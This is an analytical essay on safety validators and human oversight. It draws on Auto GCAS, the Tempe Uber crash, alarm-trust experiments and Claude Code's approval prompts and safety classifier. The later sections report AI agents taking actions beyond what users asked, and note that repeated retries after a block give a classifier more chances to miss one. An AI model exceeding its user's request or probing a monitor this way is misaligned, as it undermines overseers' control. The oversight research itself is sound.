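The pilot over the Pacific was conscious too, and was searching for another aircraft while diving at about 800 mph. Auto GCAS took over at 4,520 ft, less than 6 s from the water. Lockheed Martin counts one F-22 save, and the Safety Center counts three. Lockheed Martin said its count followed guidance from a Department of Defense safety office, and that it lacked the data for its usual analysis of the F-22 incidents. The Safety Center said it had reviewed all three incidents thoroughly.

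Even if every save were undisputed, the count would not show how much the system lowers the crash rate. It omits crashes that the system failed to prevent, any harm from needless interventions, and the hours flown with the system. A count of 12 saves could come from 13 dangerous dives, which would be an excellent record, or from 40, which would be a poor one.

A controlled comparison would need similar aircraft flying similar missions with and without Auto GCAS. According to the Safety Center's figures in Popular Science, roughly two-thirds of F-16s had the system. The other third would not be a controlled comparison group, because the Air Force did not choose at random which aircraft got the system. AFRL says that it fitted the system to the Block 40 and 50 versions, and different versions may have different pilots, missions and other equipment. Comparing crash rates before and after installation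 would have a similar weakness if training or missions had changed in the meantime.

Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, attributes 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to flying a working aircraft into the ground, and AFRL says that the system can prevent 98% of such accidents. If both figures are right, the system could prevent about 74% of pilot deaths in the aircraft that have it. With two-thirds of the fleet equipped and the same risk in every aircraft, the reduction across the fleet would be about 49%. These reductions are projections based on AFRL's claim, not measured results.

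The saves are good evidence that the system can rescue a pilot who would otherwise probably have died, particularly when the pilot is unconscious. Its effect may become easier to estimate as more aircraft get it. Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s* reports that the US Navy will begin fitting it to two more types of aircraft. If the Navy chose the order of installation at random, it could compare the crash rates of aircraft with and without the system. But crashes are rare, so even this comparison might take years to give a clear answer.

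### Checking a drive on Mars before it begins

A signal takes about twenty minutes to reach Mars, so nobody on Earth can stop a rover that is about to drive into soft sand. Engineers have to find mistakes in its route before they send the commands. NASA JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) describes how they checked two routes that a language model planned.

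Engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) gave Anthropic's model Claude orbital images and terrain slope data. Claude identified hazards such as boulder fields and sand ripples, then generated a path with waypoints, the fixed locations where the rover takes up new instructions. Anthropic's *The first AI-planned drive on another planet* adds that the model built the path from ten-metre segments, criticised and revised its own work, and wrote the commands in the rover's programming language.

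JPL then ran the commands through a "digital twin", a virtual replica of the rover, and checked more than 500,000 variables. JPL says the purpose was to ensure that the instructions were fully compatible with the rover's flight software. Anthropic describes a broader check, which predicted the rover's positions and any hazards along the route. The difference matters because a command that is compatible with the software can still send the rover into sand. Anthropic says engineers use this simulation every day, so it was not a special precaution for the model's plans.

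People also checked the plans, and Anthropic reports that the rover's drivers made only minor changes. Where the path ran through a narrow corridor between sand ripples, the drivers divided the route more precisely, because images from the ground, which the model did not have, showed the ripples more clearly. JPL's announcement says that the model planned the route "without the input of human route planners", but this is true only of the first draft, since the plan sent to Mars included the drivers' changes.

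The corridor example shows the value of checking a plan against information other than what the model used. A simulation that used only the orbital images could have made the model's mistake about the ripples. The drivers had a second source of information, as the survey drone would with a second altimeter.

The rover drove 210 m on 8 December 2025 and 246 m on 10 December. Its own navigation software steers around obstacles between waypoints, so the plan check was not its only protection. The drives show that a language model's plan can go through an existing engineering check and work. They are weak evidence of reliability, since two successes are compatible with a failure rate as high as 78% at 95% confidence. They also give little evidence of how well the simulation catches bad plans, because neither JPL nor Anthropic reports that it rejected anything.

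### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group (ATG) had fitted the car, a Volvo XC90, with experimental driving software. An ATG employee sat in the driver's seat and was supposed to take over in an emergency.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs what the software recorded as the car approached at about 44 mph:

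| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternated between vehicle and unknown | Alternated between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
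| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The sensors detected the woman in plenty of time, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time it changed the classification, it disregarded her previous positions, so it could not determine that she was walking across the road. Even if it had classified her correctly, it would have had difficulty doing so, because ATG had not programmed it to account for people crossing away from crosswalks.

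At 1.2 s, the software detected an emergency, which ATG defined as a situation that called for braking at more than 7 m/s², or for changing the braking by more than 5 m/s² per second. The software then suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and gave the employee time to take over. ATG had added this delay because it worried that false alarms would cause needless extreme manoeuvres.

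The software gave no alert when the delay began. An alert sounded 0.2 s before impact, when the software started to plan a gradual slowdown. It was designed not to brake as hard as it was allowed to if doing so would only make a collision less severe rather than prevent it. The car hit the woman at 39 mph.

The limits on braking were also a problem. Braking could increase by only 5 m/s² per second, so it would have taken 1.4 s to reach the permitted maximum of 7 m/s², and only 1.2 s remained. The speeds NTSB gives imply that the car was then about 22 m from the point of impact. A rough calculation suggests that braking within these limits, without any delay, would have reduced the impact speed only to about 35 mph. ATG later raised the limit on the rate of increase from 5 to 20 m/s² per second. With that limit and no delay, the car would have hit the woman at about 23 mph.

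This emergency procedure was a poor validator because it depended on the driving software's own perception of the scene. It could not respond until the software determined that the woman was in the car's path, and by then the software had been predicting her movement incorrectly for more than four seconds.

NTSB found that the probable cause was the employee's failure to watch the road because her phone was distracting her. She looked down for five of the last six seconds, and her account was streaming a television show throughout the trip. NTSB also blamed ATG's inadequate risk assessment and supervision, among other factors. ATG had previously put two people in each car, but in late 2017 it gave both jobs to one person.

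ATG enforced some of its limits much better than others. Its software prevented the car from driving itself outside a mapped area, but its ban on using phones depended on people obeying it and on supervisors checking video from inside the car. Supervisors rarely checked the video, and NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this employee's recordings before the crash. ATG knew the ban needed enforcement, because it had caught 18 other employees breaking it in less than a year. After the crash, it installed a camera system that sounds a chime and sends a report to a supervisor when the driver looks away for several seconds.

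### The brakes that ATG had switched off

The Volvo came with its own mature validator, City Safety. It uses radar and a camera to detect vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists, warns the driver of a likely collision, and brakes if the driver does not respond. It was active when a person drove the car, but ATG and Volvo had arranged for it to switch off whenever ATG's software took control.

ATG had technical reasons not to run both systems at once. Its radar used the same frequencies as Volvo's, so each could have misread the other's signals. The brakes also had no rule for choosing between commands from the two systems, a choice that the RTA Switch makes in ASTM F3269. ATG therefore had to choose one system, and it kept the experimental one.

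Volvo simulated what City Safety would have done. It tried 20 variations of the woman's walking speed and crossing angle, and assumed that the driver did nothing. The system warned the driver 2.5 s before the original moment of impact and started to brake 1.4 s before it. The car avoided the woman in 17 variations and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

The 85% success rate is not the probability that City Safety would have prevented the collision, because Volvo chose the variations to cover a range of possibilities and nobody knows how likely each one was. The simulation also assumed that the sensors worked ideally and that the woman walked in a straight line at constant speed. In the 17 successful cases, the car did not need to stop, because slowing down gave her time to walk out of its path. If she had stopped in front of the car, it might have hit her.

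The simulated results also look optimistic compared with the system's specifications. The NTSB says that City Safety could avoid or mitigate collisions with pedestrians at speeds up to 43 mph and reduce the car's speed by up to 28 mph. The car was travelling slightly faster than 43 mph when the simulated braking began, and a 28 mph reduction would have left it moving at about 16 mph, rather than the simulated speed of less than 10 mph.

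The NTSB concluded that City Safety might have prevented the crash or at least made it less severe, and physical tests support this. Thatcham Research, a British organisation, recreated the crash on a closed course with the same model of Volvo and a motorised dummy pushing a bicycle. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it. In separate European tests, another Volvo with the same generation of technology, travelling at speeds up to 37 mph, avoided an adult crossing the road.

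City Safety would have helped because it had its own sensors and braking rules and didn't depend on ATG's classifications. It could have responded to the woman while the driving software was still treating her as a bicycle in the next lane. NTSB found that switching City Safety off without fully replacing its capabilities had removed a layer of protection and increased the risk.

ATG resumed testing nine months later with City Safety switched on. It had moved its own radar to a different frequency and worked with Volvo on which system's braking command should take priority. It had also removed the one-second delay, allowed the software to brake hard even when that would only reduce the impact, and changed how the software predicted people's movements. In ATG's simulation, the new software recognised the woman 4.5 s before the original impact and stopped the car in time.

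ATG reported no increase in false alarms after removing the delay, but it was then testing on a one-mile loop at no more than 25 mph. At 45 mph, the speed of the crash, the software would have to react to objects farther away, so this result does not show that false alarms would remain rare.

### From single cases to rates

ATG's earlier record did not make this failure obvious. Its cars had completed the route about 50,000 times. Between September 2016 and March 2018, they were involved in 37 other crashes and incidents while driving themselves. Another vehicle hit the test car in 33 of these, the test car hit something in two, and people vandalised stationary cars in the other two.

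Calculating how often the software failed in the situation that killed the woman would require knowing how many times someone crossed in front of a car away from a crosswalk and how many times the employee had to intervene. The count of 50,000 trips includes neither number. ATG's employees told investigators that they routinely encountered such pedestrians. If the employees usually took over in time, the software could have failed often without causing an accident.

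In 25 of the 33 collisions caused by other vehicles, the other vehicle hit the test car from behind. A validator that braked needlessly could cause more collisions of this kind, so ATG had a legitimate reason to worry about false alarms. But the totals don't show whether sudden braking contributed to any of the 25, so they can't be used to decide how much delay, if any, was justified.

A detailed accident report can establish how a check failed, or that nobody had switched it on. One well-documented case proves that a particular failure is possible, and the investigation in Tempe led to specific repairs. Accident reports cannot show how common a failure is, because investigators start with an accident and rarely see the occasions when the same fault did no harm. The Air Force's count has the opposite bias, because it starts with successful rescues.

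Operators could come much closer to measuring the rates of misses and false blocks before anyone is hurt by keeping the records that both kinds of report leave out. ATG's cars already prompted the employee to mark each takeover as critical or routine. Operators would also need to log every emergency the software declared, including the false ones, and review recordings for dangers it missed.

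## Studies of operators' alerts, approvals and trust

The employee in the Tempe car got an alert 0.2 s before impact, which left her no time to brake. A validator that alerts a person instead of acting can prevent harm only if the person responds correctly and in time. Even a validator that acts by itself depends on people if they can switch it off.

### Trust, reliance and compliance

Trust is a belief, while reliance and compliance are behaviour. Research on alarms uses "reliance" more narrowly than the general sense of depending on an agent. In *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler define compliance as the tendency to act when an alert calls for it, and reliance as the tendency to do nothing when there is no alert. A manager who examines every payment that a validator flags is complying with it. If she never looks at the other payments,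 she is relying on it. She may do both without trusting the validator much, because company rules require her to examine flagged payments and she has no time to examine the others.

Trust predicts behaviour on average. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) grouped people's decisions by the trust in an AI adviser they had just reported. The correlation between trust and accepting the advice was 0.80 to 0.95, depending on the task. Over-reliance on the advice was most common when trust was 9 or 10, and under-reliance was most common when it was below 5. These correlations compare group averages, which hide much of the variation between individual decisions, so trust may be a poor guide to what one operator will do next.

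The same person can also trust an agent with one task and not another. In *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), 20 students rated a general-purpose agent on five tasks. They rated their trust higher than their wish to approve the agent's actions on the four tasks where it made suggestions they could evaluate, but much lower on the fifth, where it took an action they could not undo.

### Blocking an action or alerting a person

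An alert has to come earlier than a block, because a person needs time to respond. In the earlier example of a fighter diving at 45 degrees and 200 m/s, an automatic recovery had to start 500 m above the ground. The aircraft loses about 141 m of height per second, so if the pilot takes 2 s to respond to a warning, the warning must sound at about 780 m. The pilot is more likely to have the dive under control at 780 m than at 500 m, so the earlier warning is more likely to be false.

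In *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015) give this tendency towards false alarms as one reason warnings did not stop pilots from flying into the ground. A pilot may also be unconscious, misunderstand the warning or fly the wrong manoeuvre.

When there is time for a person to decide, the choice between blocking an action and alerting someone depends on whether the validator or the person has better information. A ledger is more reliable than a manager's memory for checking a $1,000 daily limit, so the gate should block a payment that would exceed it. An alert makes sense for a payment to a new account, because the manager can phone the seed merchant and ask whether he changed his bank account. The payment can wait for her answer. If an action can't wait, the validator needs a default for when nobody responds, such as City Safety's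 braking.

The third consideration is who is responsible for the result. Alves, Bhatt and colleagues (2018), in *Considerations in Assuring Safety of Increasingly Autonomous Systems*, explain that aviation safety currently relies on automated functions handing control back to a human. They expect that automation will have to handle more of the danger itself as it takes over work from the crew. *Beyond Human Error*, from the CRUSER research group at the Naval Postgraduate School, warns that commanders who remain responsible for the results will avoid even advanced systems if they don't trust them.

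If a person has two seconds to judge a command she can't read, her approval does more to shift the blame than to reduce the danger. Asking for approval still seems to solve the problem because it leaves a record that a person agreed.

### The arithmetic of rare danger

Suppose 1 action in 10,000 is dangerous, and a validator flags 99% of dangerous actions and 1% of harmless ones. In a million actions, the results are:

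| | Dangerous | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 99 | 9,999 | 10,098 |
| Not flagged | 1 | 989,901 | 989,902 |

Only 99 of the 10,098 alerts are real, or about 1 in 100. In general, if p is the share of actions that are dangerous, d the share of dangerous actions flagged and f the share of harmless actions flagged, the chance that an alert is real is

pd / [pd + (1 − p)f].

Catching more of the dangerous actions barely raises the share of alerts that are real. Even if the validator caught all of them (d = 100%), only 100 of 10,099 alerts would be real. To make half the alerts real, the engineers would have to reduce f, the share of safe actions that trigger an alert, from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 10,000.

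An operator can therefore reasonably doubt each alert. She can also reasonably ignore actions that raise no alert, since only 1 in about 990,000 of those is dangerous. If the agent takes 10,000 actions a day, she gets about 101 alerts, of which one is real. Checking each for a minute would take an hour and 41 minutes. If she learns to dismiss each one in a second, the validator no longer protects anything.

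A deterministic rule can avoid errors of this kind and still raise needless alerts. If the ledger is accurate, the payments cap never flags a payment within the limit. But most of the payments it flags may be ordinary large invoices, and the manager would consider those alerts just as false.

### Experiments with false alarms and misses

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested how each kind of error affects people. Thirty-two students used a joystick to follow a moving target while also watching a gauge and pressing a key if its reading left the safe range. The safe range changed every 30 seconds, and students had to work it out with some mental arithmetic, such as 5,500 plus or minus 800.

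Some students also had an automated aid that spoke when it detected a failure. The gauge left its safe range in 40 of the 80 trials after practice. One group had no aid and one had a perfect aid. A third had an aid that caught every failure but gave 32 false alarms, and a fourth had one that gave no false alarms but missed 32 failures. The researchers told the students in advance which kind of error to expect.

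The detection score below measures how well the students distinguished failures from normal readings, and a higher score is better:

| Aid | Detection score | Response time, all failures | Response time after a true alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.03 | 0.82 s | No alarms |
| Perfect | 3.20 | 0.42 s | 0.41 s |
| False alarms | 2.04 | 1.91 s | 1.69 s |
| Misses | 2.61 | 0.88 s | 0.37 s |

The students whose aid gave false alarms did worse than those with no aid, even though 40 of their 72 alarms (56%) were true, a far higher rate than 1 in 100. They agreed with 93% of the true alarms, though apparently only after checking the gauge themselves, and with 35% of the false ones.

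The false alarms also made students worse at the joystick task. In the seconds before any alarm or failure, the average tracking error was 243 in the group with false alarms and 182 in the group with misses, compared with 98 and 131 in the other two. The difference between 243 and 182 could be due to chance. The aid with false alarms never missed a failure, so these students had no reason to watch the gauge while the aid was silent, but their poor tracking suggests that they did. False alarms therefore reduced both compliance and reliance. Misses reduced only reliance, as students whose aid missed failures still responded to its alarms as fast as those with a perfect aid.

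Dixon and colleagues' test statistics imply that the false-alarm group and the miss group differed by about 1.4 standard deviations in response time and 1.6 in detection. These effects are very large, but the estimates are imprecise because each group had only seven or eight students.

An earlier eye-tracking experiment suggests the same. *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, by Wickens, Dixon and colleagues, compared the same four kinds of aid in a drone simulator. According to Dixon and colleagues, frequent false alarms made people look more at the instruments the alarm monitored and less at their other work, but the experiment was too small to be conclusive.

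Nobody knows exactly why false alarms have this effect. One explanation Dixon and colleagues offer is that people notice a false alarm immediately but may never notice a miss, so false alarms make the whole aid seem unreliable. The students in their experiment, however, learned of every error, because the screen turned green or red after each trial. A manager who dismisses a real alert about a fake invoice may not learn of the mistake for months.

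### What pilots said about ground collision avoidance

Lyons and colleagues interviewed 15 Air Force test pilots about Auto GCAS, which takes control of a fighter that is about to hit the ground. Avoiding false alarms raised the pilots' trust the most. The system's designers had anticipated this by ranking their goals: first do no harm, then do not impede the pilot, then avoid hitting the ground.

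It makes sense to put preventing crashes last because pilots can switch the system off. Suppose one version would prevent 98% of these crashes and every pilot leaves it on. Another would prevent all of them when on, but it interrupts so often that one pilot in ten switches it off. If the pilots face equal risks, the second version prevents only 90%.

The developers tested what pilots would tolerate by having them fly towards terrain and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable. The pilots then rated their anxiety, which showed whether they had pulled up earlier or later than they meant to. The nuisance budget is the time between the point where a recovery stops being a nuisance and the last point where it can still clear the ground. If a pilot would pull up 2 s before the last possible moment, the system can take over at any time in those 2 s without seeming premature. Earlier systems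 had measured this margin in height, which does not account for speed.

The pilots gave other reasons for trusting the system. They had seen how reliable it was in tests, and its 5 g pull-up was the manoeuvre they had learned to fly themselves. They could also tell when to expect a takeover, because two arrows on the cockpit display move towards each other as one approaches.

Lyons and colleagues report that the test pilots became much more accepting of the system once they stopped worrying about false alarms, and that experiencing it in action was important. This is evidence that trust grew with experience, but it comes from a small group of pilots whose job was to test the system. The lead researcher also worked for AFRL, which helped develop the system.

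Other researchers have studied pilots who use Auto-GCAS, the F-16's automatic ground collision avoidance system, in ordinary service. *Applications of the Technology Acceptance Model* analysed a survey of 142 F-16 pilots from shortly after the system entered service. Ho, Sadler and colleagues (2017) interviewed F-16 pilots during the first year of a field study, reported in *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust*. Surveys and interviews record attitudes, so to learn whether trust changes how pilots fly, researchers would also need flight data, such as how low pilots go before pulling out of a dive and how often they switch the system off.

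### What an approval rate reveals

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, traditionally asked users to approve each command before running it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* said users accepted 93% of these prompts. By August 2026 the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic takes this as a sign that many users approve by reflex.

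The 97% approval rate alone doesn't show how carefully users review commands. If 1 command in 10,000 is dangerous, a reviewer who rejects only the dangerous ones would approve 99.99%. A user who rejects 3% of commands at random, without reading any, would have the same 97% rate as one who reads them all and rejects the 3% she dislikes. Users rejected 39% of the agent's plans, which suggests that they pay more attention to plans than to single commands, but a user may also reject a safe plan because she wants the job done differently.

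*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests a better test, planting known errors in an agent's work and counting how many the reviewer catches. Anthropic did something similar with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a programming session, it replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it in 143 cases (13.6%). A classifier, a language model that judges each command, blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands.

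The classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, the testers refused six that the classifier allowed, and both stopped another 137. If either could veto a command, they would have stopped 89.6%, only slightly more than the classifier alone. If the classifier had only raised alerts and the testers had made the same decisions, the figure would have been 13%. Alerts might have made the testers more careful, but the experiment did not test this.

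The testers were not working on their own projects, so a bad approval had no consequences for them, and real users may do better. Anthropic also published the result to explain why it was making the classifier the default. The classifier is a language model, so its score is weak evidence about deterministic validators, but the testers' score is relevant to any validator that leaves the decision to a person.

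Fatigue seems to be part of the problem. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who tires in this way and finds that sending her more actions can make the agent less safe. For example, suppose a reviewer catches 90% of the dangerous actions she reviews when she gets 10 prompts a day, but only 40% when she gets 100. If the 10 most suspicious actions include 80% of the dangerous ones, reviewing those 10 stops 72% of all dangerous actions. If the top 100 include 99%, reviewing all 100 stops only about 40%.

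Blocking avoids this problem when the agent can try something else. In Anthropic's earlier tests, the classifier blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real actions that had gone beyond what the user wanted. If 1 action in 10,000 were dangerous, only about 1 block in 50 would be correct. That would be a poor alarm, but Claude gets the refusal first and usually finds a safer way or asks the user for permission. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user to approve actions. But each retry gives the classifier another chance to miss something, as Ray showed for gates that rely on judgement. Anthropic says the classifier doesn't replace careful human review when the stakes are high.

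### How users change their oversight

People approve fewer individual actions as they gain experience. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports figures from another Anthropic study of Claude Code. New users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and users with about 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Interruptions also rose with experience, from about 5% of the agent's turns to 9%.

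Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each step to watching and stepping in when necessary. That may be true, but someone who approves every step has little need to interrupt. Also, 17% of interruptions happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, which has nothing to do with danger. People who stay for 750 sessions may also have trusted the agent more from the start.

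Users can also write deterministic rules that bypass the prompts. Anthropic found that by June 2026, 49.5% of command-line users of Claude Code had created a rule that automatically allowed some commands. For 5% of users, the rule allowed every command, and another 43% had rules so broad that they checked almost nothing, such as one allowing any Python program.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested user-written rules with 113 people without a software background. Each participant supervised a simulated agent through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the user's request. One group decided whether to approve each action, another had a model review the actions, and a third set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing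 private information.

The group with rules stopped only about 40% of the seven unwanted actions. That was 20 percentage points less than the group that approved each action (95% confidence interval 8 to 32) and 14.5 points less than the model (3 to 26). The software applied the rules correctly, but participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules and then approved most of the unwanted actions they were asked about. A person had approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that went through, and the other 15 ran automatically. The rules reduced the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but they did not clearly save time once Yan counted the time spent setting them.

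"Never" would have stopped these actions, but also requested ones in three of the four categories. A narrower rule, such as a spending cap, could separate some of these actions from the requested ones in advance.

### Whether a validator breeds overconfidence

A validator could do harm if people expect it to catch the agent's mistakes and so watch the agent less or give it riskier work. *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?* (Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues, 2009) describes apparent over-reliance on automation as a recognised source of bad outcomes.

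Evidence of lower vigilance is easier to find. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people do programming tasks with an agent. Sometimes the agent's code was correct, sometimes it had a defect that passed the automated checks, and sometimes it had a defect that made them fail. Participants readily found the defects when the checks failed, but when the checks passed, they often missed the defects and felt highly confident. Some looked at the code only in a general way, and others saw evidence of the defect but misinterpreted it. Every task had checks, so the experiment does not show whether people would have looked more carefully without them.

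There is less evidence on whether these safeguards lead people to take more risks. Lyons and colleagues worry that a pilot who overtrusts Auto GCAS may fly more aggressively, and that the arrows on the display could help the pilot do so, but they do not report any cases of this. Anthropic says that business customers who use its classifier complete about 25% more code changes. People may be giving the agent more work, or the busiest programmers may have adopted the classifier first. The figure does not show whether the work is riskier.

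The effect of an operator's overconfidence depends on the validator. If a gate misses 10% of the dangerous actions it should stop, the operator would have to expose the company to ten times as many such actions to cancel the gate's benefit. If the gate misses half, twice as many would be enough. If a cap on total payments works, the maximum daily loss stays the same however careless the operator becomes.

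The greater danger is in what the gate doesn't check. Suppose that each month the payments assistant proposes ten payments over the cap and ten for fake invoices, and that the manager reads everything and catches half of each kind, so ten bad payments go out. The company then adds a gate that stops every payment over the cap but can't detect fake invoices. If the manager keeps reading, five bad payments go out. If she stops reading because the gate has passed the payments, all ten fake invoices are paid, and the company makes as many bad payments as it did without the gate.

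Defenders of validators can reply that visible limits and explained interventions help people judge a system correctly. A manager who sees "within the daily cap; invoice not checked" has less reason to assume that someone has checked the invoice. The test pilots said the arrows helped them anticipate the system, and the students in *Assistant or Actor?* wanted more control where they could not undo a mistake. One person interviewed by Dissanayake and colleagues had started checking more carefully after an AI cited an article that did not exist.

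But the experiment by Dixon and colleagues shows that people who know a system's limits don't always adjust to them well. Students who knew that their aid would miss failures sensibly watched the gauge more and still responded quickly to alarms. Students who knew that their aid would give false alarms could have ignored the gauge whenever the aid was silent, but apparently did not.

No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have added a deterministic validator to an agent for some operators but not others and directly measured their trust. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) calls for long-term studies of whether users' trust comes to match an agent's actual reliability. Such a study could give two groups of managers the same payments assistant, add a gate for only one group, and plant both payments over the cap and fake invoices. A third group could have a gate that also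 displays what it has not checked. If managers with the ordinary gate caught fewer fake invoices than those with no gate, the gate would have made them overconfident, and the third group's results would show whether displaying the unchecked items helped.
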